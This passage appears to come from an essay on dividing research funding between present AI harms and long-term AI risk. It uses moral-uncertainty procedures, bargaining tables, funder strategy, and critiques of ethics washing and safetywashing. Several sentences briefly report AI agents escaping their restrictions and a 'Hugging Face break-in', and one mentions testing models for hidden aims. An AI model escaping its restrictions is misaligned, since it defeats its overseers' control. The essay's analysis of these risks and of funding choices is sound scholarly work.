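The calculation also needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Open Philanthropy gave an example in 2018. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chicken's life matters at least 1% as much as a human's, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough to justify spending a great deal on farm animals. But if the unit is chicken lives, a person is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an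 astronomical number on the second, so the average strongly favours spending on people. The foundation's board would face a similar choice between counting future lives and counting wrongs put right.

### Dividing the money in advance

Open Philanthropy divided its money among several worldviews, meaning sets of debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gave two main arguments for this, one of which is about diminishing returns. He guessed that beyond a certain point, ten times the money does only about twice the good. Suppose a donor is choosing among ten worldviews, and one looks five times as good as each of the others. Putting everything into the best one does 10 units of good, while dividing the money evenly does 14. But if the best one looked 100 times as good, concentrating the money would do 200 units of good and dividing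 it only 109. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, as many longtermists believe theirs is.

His other argument doesn't have this weakness. He argues that people with different values, before they knew which of them would be rich, would probably agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on what the others cared about. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings. Nobody made such a promise, so a donor who prefers only one cause can deny that it binds her. But the foundation's board could make a real one, and today's majority would have a reason to sign because it may be a minority in ten years.

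Open Philanthropy's 2018 plans show how splitting a budget can limit the influence of astronomical stakes. Its update that year reported a greater than 10% chance that its author would come to believe preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than the present lives it saved. Multiplying that chance by that value would send practically every dollar to long-term causes. Instead, Open Philanthropy expected to give them at least half its money and reserve about 10% for "straightforward charity", such as proven health programmes.

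The update describes an even split as blunt and unprincipled, and useful mainly as a starting point. A fixed share can prevent one side from funding an exceptional opportunity. For example, the board's near-term members may have used up their 60 units when a whistle-blower offers proof that a benefits agency's software is cutting off thousands of families. The long-term members could lend them 5 units against next year's budget. Open Philanthropy wanted to allow for deals like this, which give a worldview more money when it has unusually good projects.

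Worldviews that the funder doesn't recognise get no share. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists the four that now guide its grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. None of them is about rights or repairing injustice. An audit of AI hiring tools would probably have to compete with malaria nets on measurable gains in wellbeing, and it would probably lose. Coefficient therefore spreads its money across very different causes but does little to split it between present AI harms and long-term AI risk.

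### A parliament and a market

Newberry and Ord would replace fixed shares with an imaginary parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so present harms would have 60 delegates and long-term risk 40. If the delegates only voted, the majority would give present harms the whole budget. Newberry and Ord therefore have them bargain as if a lottery would follow, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The near-term delegates then face a 40% chance of getting nothing. If the first money spent on a cause does the most good, both sides should prefer a guaranteed split of about 60 to 40 over the lottery.

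After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins and no lottery takes place. Imaginary delegates can't find this out, but members of a real board would, and the majority would soon stop making concessions. To prevent this, the board would have to hold the lottery or write the minority's share into its rules.

Claiming astronomical stakes doesn't bring a view any more delegates. It only gives its delegates a reason to concede on other votes in order to win this one. If the parliament takes each decision separately, however, it can't arrange such exchanges, and every delegate may end up worse off than under a package deal. Voting can also go round in a circle when there are three options. Suppose three equal groups rank audits, interpretability and pathogen defence like this:

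| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audits | Interpretability | Pathogen defence |
| B | Interpretability | Pathogen defence | Audits |
| C | Pathogen defence | Audits | Interpretability |

Audits beat interpretability by two groups to one, interpretability beats pathogen defence, and pathogen defence beats audits. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner.

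Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a market. Each side gets a share of the budget in proportion to the probability of its view, which it can spend as it likes or trade. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and no trade would benefit both sides, the budget stays split 60 to 40. If several trades would, the winner is the one with the highest product of the two sides' gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash. A trade that gains each side 4 scores 16 and beats one that gains them 2 and 6, which scores 12. The rule doesn't require comparing one side's units with the other's, so if the long-term side multiplies its values by a million, the scores become 16 million and 12 million and the same trade wins.

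Trade matters most when the two sides would otherwise cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, she achieves nothing by either standard, so buying malaria nets would be better by both. AI funders could waste money in the same way by paying for rival campaigns over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

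A proportional split can also fail when a project needs a minimum amount of funding. If a laboratory needs at least 80 units to operate, giving it 40 may achieve nothing. The two sides would then do better to take turns, with one getting the whole budget in three years out of five and the other getting it in two.

| Procedure | Present harms / long-term risk | If long-term stakes count a million times as much |
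|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 / 0 | No change |
| Expected value, constant returns | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Expected value, each doubling equally good | 60 / 40 | Almost 0 / 100 |
| Division by worldview | 60 / 40 | No change, unless the funder finds the view more credible |
| Parliament with bargaining | About 60 / 40 | Long-term delegates give way on other issues to gain more here |
| Market | 60 / 40, or a trade | No change |

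Philosophers still disagree about which procedure is best. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred expected value. The published version of their paper left the question open.

How the board should split its budget depends largely on what its members disagree about. If one thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 10% and another thinks it is 0.01%, they disagree about a fact. They should argue about the evidence and use expected value, because it makes no sense to divide money fairly between a good forecast and a bad one. If they agree on the risk but not on whether living victims come first, evidence won't settle the matter, and bargaining is the better procedure. Most real disputes about AI budgets involve both kinds of disagreement, so the board should find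 out how far its members agree on the facts before it assigns anyone a share.

### Four proposals for reconciliation

Researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid having to split the budget. Seth Baum described the two camps in 2018 as "presentists" and "futurists", as Prunkl and Whittlestone recount. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, he argued that the more important divide is between people who build AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. He asked both camps to encourage AI developers to care about society, do technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover all AI. He expected advocates would often do best to emphasise near-term AI, because it interests more people. His proposals give the camps a common cause against indifference to social benefit,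 but two researchers who both want to benefit society can still compete for the same grant.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake and asked researchers to pay more attention to the connections. For example, the rules governments make for today's systems may shape what they can do about later ones. A researcher following this advice would ask how a present problem might grow, or what present experience can teach us about a future one. The advice is sensible, but a funder can't tell from a connection between two problems how much to spend on each, and some problems are barely connected.

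The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people support the same decision for different reasons. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements for AI policy, with scholars in both camps cooperating on selected policies while keeping their own views. This is the most practical of the proposals because neither camp has to persuade the other. But it leaves out everything that only one camp wants, which may be most of the budget. The agreement may also break down over details, when the camps' different reasons lead them to want different rules.

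Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, asked people to separate their assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. A suspicion that a company talks about extinction to avoid regulation, for example, isn't evidence about the probability of extinction. They warned that without a better discussion, society might fail to manage either kind of risk. Their advice would improve the board's meetings, but it doesn't settle how members should vote if they have assessed each risk honestly and still disagree.

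### When does joint work beat an even split?

All four proposals are most useful if there is work that both camps want. Suppose the board splits its 100 units evenly and each camp spends 50 on its own work, which it values at 1 per unit. If neither camp values the other's work, each gets a value of 50. If they instead put all 100 units into a joint project that each values at 0.7 per unit, each gets 70. Joint work is better for both whenever each camp values a unit of it at more than half a unit of its own work.

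That threshold rises if the camps see some value in each other's work. If each values a unit of the other's work at 0.2, an even split is worth 60 to each, so a unit of joint work must be worth more than 0.6 to beat it.

Even a good joint project can fail if each camp decides alone. With joint work at 0.7, the results are:

| | Long-term camp pays for joint work | Long-term camp pays for its own work |
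|---|---|---|
| Near-term camp pays for joint work | 70 each | Near-term 35, long-term 85 |
| Near-term camp pays for its own work | Near-term 85, long-term 35 | 50 each |

Each camp does better by spending on its own work, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 70. The foundation can prevent this by releasing money for the joint project only when both camps contribute.

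The two camps needn't contribute equally. Suppose the near-term camp values each unit spent on interpretability at 0.3 and the long-term camp values it at 0.8. With equal contributions, the near-term camp would lose out. But if it pays 10 units and the long-term camp pays 30, the total of 40 is worth 12 to the near-term camp and 32 to the long-term camp, so both gain. Such a deal is possible whenever the two values add up to more than 1.

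Nobody seems to have measured these values for real projects. An audit of one firm's hiring tool probably fails the test for equal funding, since it offers little to someone worried about loss of control. A legal right for outside auditors to examine companies' AI systems is a better candidate, because testing for discrimination and testing for deception both require access.

Whether interpretability passes depends on the system. A method that explained why a language model rejected an applicant and also revealed whether it was hiding its aims would easily pass, but the near-term camp shouldn't pay half the cost of research that concerns only the largest models. Roytburg and Miller suggest another overlap, between work on accountability and research on how people can supervise complex AI systems.

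Incident reporting looks most likely to pass. Both camps need to know what has gone wrong, and the AI Incident Database already covers discrimination and the Hugging Face break-in. The camps would still argue about who should report what. Near-term researchers would want reports from people whom a system has rejected or misidentified, while long-term researchers would want companies to report dangerous behaviour in internal tests before it hurt anyone. Collecting both kinds of report might cost more, but one office could do it with the same staff and legal powers.

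To estimate the values, the board could ask each camp how much of its own work it would give up for 10 units of a joint project. Each camp has an incentive to understate its interest so the other pays more, and if both do, they may lose a project they both want. Researchers in the two fields rarely write together, so a new joint team may get less done in its first year.

### What should a public funder do about private donors?

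A research council divides its budget after donors have already divided theirs. It can follow their split, fill the gaps they leave or ignore them. Suppose private donors give 80 units to long-term risk and 20 to present harms, and the council has 60 units and wants the two fields to end up equal. To fill the gap, it would give all 60 to present harms, so that each field gets 80 in total.

But suppose the donors want long-term risk to have 80% of all the money, wherever it comes from. When the council puts 60 units into present harms, the donors move their own 20 units from present harms to long-term risk.

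| Council's policy | Council gives, present / long-term | Total if donors don't react | Total if donors aim for 20 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow donors | 12 / 48 | 32 / 128 | 32 / 128 |
| Ignore donors | 30 / 30 | 50 / 110 | 32 / 128 |
| Fill the gap | 60 / 0 | 80 / 80 | 60 / 100 |

Filling the gap still gets more money to work on present harms than the other policies do, but it leaves the fields unequal, and a third of the council's money in effect pays for more long-term research. If the council had only 20 units, its choice would make no difference, because the donors could reach their preferred totals of 24 and 96 whatever it did.

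Large donors take account of one another's giving. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) announced an increase from $175 million to $1 billion in grants to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The main reason was that Coefficient expected more money later, from its own backers and from others. It warned that some donors might now give elsewhere because each further dollar would do less good, and it called that response partly rational. It hoped that others would later "pick up the baton". This evidence is about global health, and it suggests that donors can respond to others' giving by cutting back or by giving more, as Coefficient did when it expected others to give more later.

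A council can make donors less likely to withdraw by paying for things they rarely fund, such as permanent posts or a public register of incidents. It can also offer matching grants, so that a field loses public money too when a donor leaves. But matching favours whatever donors already like, so the council would have to cap it for the richer field.

Public money also needs a justification that private money doesn't. A donor may act on a philosophy that most people reject, but a council spends taxes from people who never chose it. If the council follows donors, a few rich people direct public spending as well as their own. Funding what donors neglect doesn't free it from their influence, because the council then matches whatever they spend on long-term risk with spending on present harms. The council should therefore set its priorities on grounds it can defend to citizens, and consult donors'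 plans mainly to avoid paying twice for the same project.

A budget can be democratically legitimate without following opinion polls. Polls could neglect victims of a faulty benefits system, who may be a small minority, and people born in 2080, who have no vote. A legislature could decide the broad shares after a public debate, perhaps with advice from a citizens' assembly, and leave the choice of projects to specialists. The council should publish its reasons, so that voters who disagree can change the shares at the next election.

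### Earmarks, lotteries and short fellowships

The simplest way to protect a minority is an earmark. If each field is guaranteed at least 30 of the 100 units, a few months of alarm about one field can't empty the other's budget. But earmarks encourage applicants to relabel their work, as Frank and Klincewicz say academics already do with AI ethics. And if a field has too few good proposals, its earmark pays for bad ones unless the money can carry over to the next year.

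Open calls avoid fixed shares, but they aren't neutral. If one field submits 150 applications and the other 50, the first will get 75% of the money when success rates and grant sizes are equal. The choice of reviewers can matter even more. Machine-learning engineers may mark down interviews with rejected applicants as anecdotes, while sociologists may mark down an experiment on simulated agents as unrealistic. Mixed panels help if each project gets at least one reviewer who understands its methods.

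In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy has chosen some of its small research grants this way since 2022. Drawing lots saves reviewers from inventing tiny differences between good proposals and reduces the effect of a panel's prejudices. The council still has to decide how to divide the chances of funding between fields. A single draw favours the field with more applicants, while a separate draw for each field means earmarking money for each.

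Lotteries are more useful when the budget can't be divided, as with the university's single post. If the committee is split 60–40 between its two finalists, it could hold a draw with those odds. Many academics would dislike choosing a colleague this way, even though the committee thinks the candidates are equally good. The committee could also agree that whichever field loses this time gets the next post, which would be better for both fields if the university can be trusted to honor the agreement.

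Short fellowships would let the university hire from both fields at once. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, the $7.5 million needed to employ one scholar for thirty years would fund ten three-year fellowships, five in each field. The university could change the balance as the evidence changed. But fellows spend much of their last year looking for another job, and people with families may not apply. Someone on a three-year contract may also hesitate to criticise a company or donor who could pay for the next one.

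None of these devices increases the total money available to the two fields. To increase it, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Both camps can support this without agreeing on how to divide the third, so it is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

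A one-third rule would greatly increase funding for safety and ethics. The two fields together accounted for about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller started with. If a public AI programme of 100 units now gives each field 3, the rule would raise their combined share from 6 units to 33. Even if one field then got ten times as much as the other, the one with less would still have its 3 units. Most of the new money would come from research on making AI more capable or on new uses for it, so the main opponents would be companies and the researchers who lose grants.

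Because newcomers take years to train, the programme could raise the share in steps, say from 6% to 15% and then to 33%. A company might reach a third by counting its customer-service filters and server security as safety. A funder or legislator who adopted the rule would therefore have to define what counts and let outsiders check the accounts. The rule would also need a minimum share for each field, so that one field couldn't take nearly all the new money.

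## When is misallocation an abuse of AI ethics?

A company that met the one-third rule by counting its customer-service filters as safety research would be using the word "safety" to avoid spending money on it. Most people would call that an abuse. It is less clear whether the term fits a well-meaning research council that funds its tenth project on chatbots when nobody in the country works on the ethics of climate adaptation. Both are misallocations, meaning divisions of resources that do less good, or are less just, than an available alternative. Frank and Klincewicz discuss both kinds of case as abuses of AI ethics.

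They mainly compare AI ethics with other causes, such as poverty and climate change, rather than present harms with long-term risk. Their argument is therefore relevant to both of the university's finalists.

### From unclear boundaries to a duty to prioritise

The argument has five steps:

1. Academics, governments and the media have limited resources for topics of public importance.
2. AI ethics has no clear boundaries, so people treat the presence of AI somewhere in a problem as enough to make it a problem for AI ethics.
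3. AI ethics therefore draws in work that belongs to law, political philosophy or engineering ethics.
4. Time spent on "AI ethics" is time not spent on other concerns, some of which matter more.
5. People who control the resources therefore have a duty to put some concerns ahead of others.

Frank and Klincewicz explain the boundary problem by comparing AI to electricity. A hospital short of ventilators has to decide which patients get one. Ventilators run on electricity, but that hardly ever helps the hospital decide, and it would be odd to hand the question to a specialist in "electricity ethics". AI can be just as incidental to a moral problem.

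Frank and Klincewicz's main example is software that predicts reoffending. If the fault lies in how someone collected the training data, research ethics already covers it. If the data reflect unequal policing, the problem belongs to the ethics of policing or to criminal law. And if it is wrong to pick out future criminals this way at all, it would be just as wrong to do it with a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers. Another example is the Ariane rocket disaster, in which programmers had reused old code. So many people contribute to a failure like that that it is hard to say who is to blame. AI systems raise the same difficulty, but as far as Frank and Klincewicz know, the rocket involved no AI.

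Their working definition is that AI ethics should study AI systems that people can use for purposes involving values. This excludes very little, since almost any purpose involves values. They narrow the field more by requiring AI ethicists to argue first that their problem is ethical and of special concern for AI. To decide what counts as AI, they defer to computer scientists, though they admit this rule is easier to apply than to defend. Some courts score defendants with a short checklist that few computer scientists would call AI. If the checklist and a machine-learning model make the same mistakes about black defendants, the rule puts only the model within AI ethics.

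Electricity is an imperfect comparison for AI because triage software, unlike electricity, might decide who gets a ventilator. Frank and Klincewicz accept that AI raises some problems of its own. For instance, people may be unable to tell how a system reached a decision, or who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone.

The argument is weakest where it moves from blurred boundaries to wasted resources. Suppose a criminologist gets €300,000 to study predictive policing. If she would have done the same study as police ethics, the AI label has wasted nothing. The label does harm only if, because of it, the money goes to a less important question, the work goes to someone less qualified, or people choose the wrong remedy.

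Another of Frank and Klincewicz's examples is the 2023 open letter that asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" They object that this makes job loss look mainly like an AI problem, when globalisation, badly regulated capitalism and older kinds of automation also cause it. The objection is a little harsh, because a letter about AI can ask about AI's effect on jobs without claiming that nothing else affects them. The more serious worry is that a legislator who took AI to be the main cause could choose the wrong policy. A six-month pause in training large models would do nothing for a town that lost its factory to cheaper labour abroad. Frank and Klincewicz also wonder why people like Elon Musk don't sign open letters about globalised capitalism. That is a fair question about Musk, but signing a letter takes little time, so which letters he signs is weak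 evidence about where research money should go.

The examples from universities fit the argument better. Funding calls and job openings there reward people for relabelling their work as AI ethics. When a council puts "AI" into a call for applications, it changes what people study, or at least what they say they study.

Frank and Klincewicz are cautious about speculation on the future of AI but do not want to forbid it. They list the usual complaints that such work is uncertain, often lacks rigour, can spread unwarranted hype or fear, and may distract from urgent present problems. They still defend thought experiments, however far-fetched, because these help philosophers find out what people value. But they ask for a distinction between wild speculation and scenarios meant as predictions. A philosopher may therefore imagine a superintelligence to test a theory of well-being, but she needs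 evidence if she tells a funder that one is coming.

### Should the ethicists work on the climate?

The last chapter of Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (2020) is called "It's the Climate, Stupid! On Priorities, the Anthropocene, and Elon Musk's Car in Space". According to Santoni de Sio's review *Ethics of AI* (2021), Coeckelbergh asks in this chapter whether people should bother so much about AI ethics while war, poverty, lack of water and climate change are far from solved.

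In the Social Trends Institute's *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, Coeckelbergh criticises technology billionaires for investing in space travel that does little for problems on Earth, but he does not conclude that ethicists should leave AI alone. He thinks AI can help to predict weather events and manage energy use. He also warns that data centres use a lot of energy, and that people in places that flood regularly will suffer more from climate change than others. An ethicist could therefore work on AI and the climate at once, for example by studying who bears the burdens of a new data centre.

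An ethicist who has to choose between the two problems needs to know how much one more ethicist would add to each, as well as how big each problem is. Most climate money may go to turbines rather than to questions of fairness, so another ethicist could still be useful there.

Frank and Klincewicz take up the chapter's concern about techno-solutionism, the belief that the right technology can fix a complicated social problem. People who believe this may put off political action while they wait for an invention. Those debating the ethics of care robots, for instance, can overlook the possibility that a care home needs more staff and better pay. Critics of self-driving cars similarly argue that the money should go to trains.

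Heilinger (2022), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics. A Constructive Critique*, raises the related question of whether people should treat a given problem as a technological one at all. He wants AI ethics to counter the hype and to address background injustices that it has neglected. This would widen the field, which Frank and Klincewicz want to narrow. Suppose a council has €1 million for the ethics of care robots, and an AI ethicist concludes that the real problem is nurses' pay. On the narrow view, she should pass the problem to a specialist in health policy, whereas on Heilinger's view she should cover it in her own report.

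Under the narrow view, the problem goes to someone who knows more about pay. But the council's money is for robots, so that specialist may never receive any of it. Heilinger's advice is better for a funder who can't move money between programmes.

### An ethics for every technology

Sætra and Danaher (2022), in *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics*, accept that every technology raises moral questions but see no need for a separate ethics of each one. Computer ethics, AI ethics, data ethics, information ethics, robot ethics and machine ethics already exist side by side. They find this worrying because the boundaries between the subfields are unclear, researchers duplicate one another's work, and people may overlook more basic insights from ethics itself. They propose a hierarchy of fields, in which higher-level and older kinds of ethics often cover what is at stake in a specific technology.

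Specialists in robot ethics, AI ethics and data ethics could duplicate each other's work by each writing about whether an old man can refuse to let a home robot film him. If none of them reads the others, or the existing work on privacy in nursing, a funder pays three times for roughly the same argument.

In *Divide and Rule?*, Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023) reply that Sætra and Danaher chose examples that suit their case, almost all of them from computing, where the subfields naturally overlap. The ethics of nanotechnology, genetics and neuroscience are easier to tell apart. Neuroethics went through a long argument in its early days about whether it deserved to exist, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda think it has since earned its place.

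They also argue that applied ethics doesn't only apply general principles to cases but draws some of its content from the practice it studies, so a specialist can learn things about a technology that a generalist would miss. They deny that a discipline needs sharp boundaries. If two fields share problems, their members need to know how the fields are related and talk to each other.

Llorca Albareda and Rueda are probably right about boundaries, since few disciplines have sharp ones. That weakens Frank and Klincewicz's argument too, because unclear borders alone don't show that AI ethics is wasting anything. But duplication is a separate problem, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda accept that subfields sometimes treat the same issue without dialogue. A funder can check for duplication fairly easily by asking applicants which earlier work, in any field, has dealt with their question.

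New subfields keep appearing. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) discusses calls for a "quantum ethics", whose supporters say that quantum technologies raise moral questions unlike those of any earlier technology. By contrast, some of the experts interviewed for *Integrating ethics in AI development* (2024) saw no need to "reinvent the wheel" for AI in health care, because medicine already has codes and rules. A hospital that followed their advice would start from its existing consent rules and pay an AI specialist only for what those rules don't cover.

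### When does waste become abuse?

The word "abuse" usually implies that somebody is to blame. Frank and Klincewicz use it more loosely, since they say research money can go to the wrong place "without any kind of ill-intention". Ordinary language gives this usage some support, because a person can abuse a drug or a metaphor without meaning harm. But if every misallocation is an abuse, the word no longer distinguishes a foundation that guessed wrong from one that lied. Four cases show how much the blame can vary.

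Some misallocation is honest error. In 2021 Santoni de Sio praised Coeckelbergh for arguing that worries about superintelligence were ethically irrelevant for the time being, since nobody seemed close to general AI. A university that followed this advice and declined to hire anyone working on loss of control may have made a mistake, given that OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions only five years later. But it had no strong reason to reject the expert advice. Calling its decision an abuse would be unfair and would teach committees to hide their reasoning.

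Negligence is worse, because the person could easily have found out. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* (2022) cites comparisons of 22, 84 and 91 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and an inventory by the research group AlgorithmWatch that lists 173 documents. Most agree on general principles such as justice, transparency and avoiding harm. A ministry that paid consultants to write another set without reading any of the existing ones would probably pay for the same principles again. Doing this once would be careless with public money, and it would start to become abuse if the ministry did it every year and ignored people who pointed out the mistake.

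Self-interested relabelling is only sometimes an abuse. A sociologist who studies warehouse work might add "AI" to the title of her proposal because the call requires it. If the warehouse uses scheduling software and she describes the study accurately, she has only put it in the funder's terms. If no AI is involved and she implies that there is, she takes money from an honest applicant who would have done what the funder wanted. This is a small abuse, and the funder shares the blame because its call rewards it.

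The clearest case of deliberate diversion comes from the tobacco industry. From 1954, American cigarette companies funded research through a joint committee, much of it on causes of disease other than smoking, such as heredity. Some of the science was sound, but the companies used it to keep open the question of whether smoking causes disease. In 2006 a federal court, relying heavily on the companies' internal documents, found that they had deceived the public for decades. Critics suspect AI companies of something similar when those companies fund ethics work or talk about extinction. The suspicion may be justified in some cases, but it needs the kind of evidence the court had against the tobacco companies.

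So the word "abuse" fits best when someone knowingly exploits people's trust in ethics research, or keeps wasting other people's money after fair warning. Whether a division of resources is bad depends instead on the standards of cost, repair and fairness from the earlier comparisons. A funder can divide its money badly without abusing AI ethics. A company that falsely describes one cheap project as ethics research does commit an abuse, even though it hardly changes how resources are divided.

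### Paying for the appearance of ethics

Companies and governments can spend money on looking ethical without changing what they do. Critics have several names for this and for related ways of avoiding scrutiny:

| Practice | What the organisation does | A possible sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | Advertises ethical commitments to calm concern about its conduct | Its ethics committee has no power to delay a product |
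| Ethics shopping | Picks the principles or advisers that restrict it least | It drops advisers after unwelcome advice |
| Ethics dumping | Moves research or products to places with weaker rules | It tests abroad what it could not test at home |
| Ethics shirking | Shifts its activities to ones that need no ethical oversight | A research project becomes a "product trial" |
| Safetywashing | Presents ordinary product improvements as progress on safety | Its safety scores rise only because its models are more capable |

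Frank and Klincewicz use "bluewashing" for superficial measures of this kind, by analogy with a polluter that sponsors green events. In their example, a company appoints a public relations expert as its AI ethicist, and its ethics committee promotes transparency but does nothing to stop harmful uses of the company's own algorithms. The committee may cost very little. Its main effect is on legislators, who may decide that the company needs no further rules. AlgorithmWatch made a similar complaint about guidelines: "there is a lot of virtue signalling going on and few efforts of enforcement".

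Frank and Klincewicz's example of ethics shopping is the British government, which disbanded its data ethics advisory board in 2023. Anonymous members told a reporter that the government had not received their work well. The department responsible said it preferred to pick advisers from an outside pool as it needed them. Frank and Klincewicz say that nothing definitive can be concluded without the details, but then conclude that the government was in effect shopping for ethics. That conclusion goes too far, because a pool could also let the department consult a specialist in medical data one month and in policing the next. If the department published the advice it rejected, outsiders could tell whether it was choosing advisers for their expertise or because they agreed with it.

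Formally belonging to an official group does not protect ethicists from this abuse either. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, the philosophers Metzinger and Coeckelbergh criticised the European Commission's white paper on AI after serving on the Commission's expert group. The introduction to their article asks whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

Safetywashing is the equivalent abuse in AI safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined whether the general capability scores of many language models predicted their results on tests that researchers use to measure safety. For many of the tests they did, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model for commercial reasons, see its score on such a test go up, and report this as progress on safety.

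The result doesn't show that companies do this on purpose, and a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But if a score would rise anyway as models become more capable, a grant to raise it adds little, even when everyone involved is sincere. Funders should favour work on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

Accusations of ethics washing can also do damage. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) cites the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's warning against turning criticism of ethics washing into a dismissal of ethics itself. If a company expects the same criticism whether its ethics team is real or just for show, its cheapest option is to have no team. Critics can avoid this by asking what powers the team has and what it has done with them, such as how many products it has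 delayed.

### What funders' money does to research

Ethics washing mostly concerns what organisations say about themselves. Funders can also influence what independent researchers study, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. A company or donor that funds only one kind of question for ten years helps to train a generation of researchers who work on it.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They traced the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could identify had received money from these companies. This gives the companies a lot of potential influence over people who advise governments on AI.

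It is weaker evidence of actual influence. A company may have paid for a computer chip project unrelated to ethics, and it may prefer researchers who already agree with it. Such selection is different from bribery, but it still matters because it helps agreeable researchers get ahead of critical ones. The four universities are also among the most prominent in the field, and philosophers or lawyers who write about AI may depend on companies much less. One could measure the effect on conclusions by comparing what the same people published before and after they took the money.

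There is better evidence of influence inside companies, where the employer can forbid something outright. Gebru's departure from Google is an example, and it is easy to see how it might have affected colleagues who were planning their own papers.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the other community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a well-funded network that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. In their account, its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read a forum, get career advice from people who share its assumptions, win a prize for an essay that builds on them, and later advise a government.

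Ahmed and colleagues describe how a belief can spread, which doesn't settle whether it is true. Most successful fields recruit students and reward them for building on shared assumptions. This is more dangerous in research on long-term AI risk because a few donors provide so much of the money, and a young researcher who doubts the risk of extinction may have nowhere else to apply. Carnegie Council's *Deus Ex Machina Diabolus Ex Machina* argues more generally that private donors increasingly define what counts as a risk from AI, without much public scrutiny. This claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Coefficient Giving's share of the known funding makes it plausible for long-term risk.

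Near-term researchers also depend on donors, as AI Now's grant from Humanity AI shows. A foundation that dislikes talk of extinction could discourage a grantee from saying that the Hugging Face break-in had changed her mind. A longtermist donor could likewise discourage a grantee from saying the opposite. Funders on both sides could reduce this pressure by paying some of their critics and by giving grants that do not depend on the results.

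### Can the money move, and who is abusing what?

The opportunity-cost argument works only if the resources could have gone to something better, and often they could not. Suppose a ministry has €10 million for AI and offers €300,000 of it to a philosopher. If she refuses because she thinks global poverty matters more, the money goes to an engineer, not to the poor. But she could spend the next three years working on poverty herself if somebody paid her salary. So the argument is stronger against scholars who choose their subjects freely and governments that set the overall budget than against officials who have to spend an AI budget on AI.

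Each camp can also accuse the other of abusing AI ethics. University of Southampton's *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (2026) lists the existential threat from advanced AI among the field's "non-problems". According to the essay, there is no evidence beyond thought experiments and the like that superintelligent systems would pursue harmful goals on their own. The paper appeared in January, six months before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave at least limited evidence from real systems. The essay also raises the question of whether the danger is more serious than climate change, another pandemic or nuclear war. A safety researcher could likewise ask whether the harms from a dating app's software are more serious than those threats.

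Much near-term work does badly on Frank and Klincewicz's boundary test, because courts and employers discriminated long before they had software, and law and political philosophy already study why. Loss of control does well, because the problem would not exist without AI, and a simple device such as a magic eight ball cannot break out of a test. However, long-term research is more exposed to their warnings about speculation. A funder could argue against either kind of work by applying only the test or only the warnings, so their advice does not determine which to fund.

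A third difficulty is that the AI label may attract money for research on old injustices that funders had ignored. Before the Dutch benefits scandal, a lawyer who wanted to study how officials treat poor families might have struggled to interest anyone. Because the scandal involved an algorithm, she can now apply to an AI programme. If her findings lead officials to read a family's file before stopping its payments, the label has done some good.

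The label also gives her a reason to focus on the part of the injustice that involves software. An AI programme will more readily pay her to correct a risk model than to question the harsh rules behind it, though both harmed the Dutch parents. Heilinger's proposal to bring background injustices into AI ethics would help, as long as funders let researchers study causes outside the software.

### Would trained philosophers do better?

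Frank and Klincewicz think many of these abuses are possible because anyone can call themselves an AI ethicist. They describe computer scientists, businesspeople and even celebrities doing so. They would reserve the work for people who have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, publish in respected journals and belong to the profession, and who should also understand the technology.

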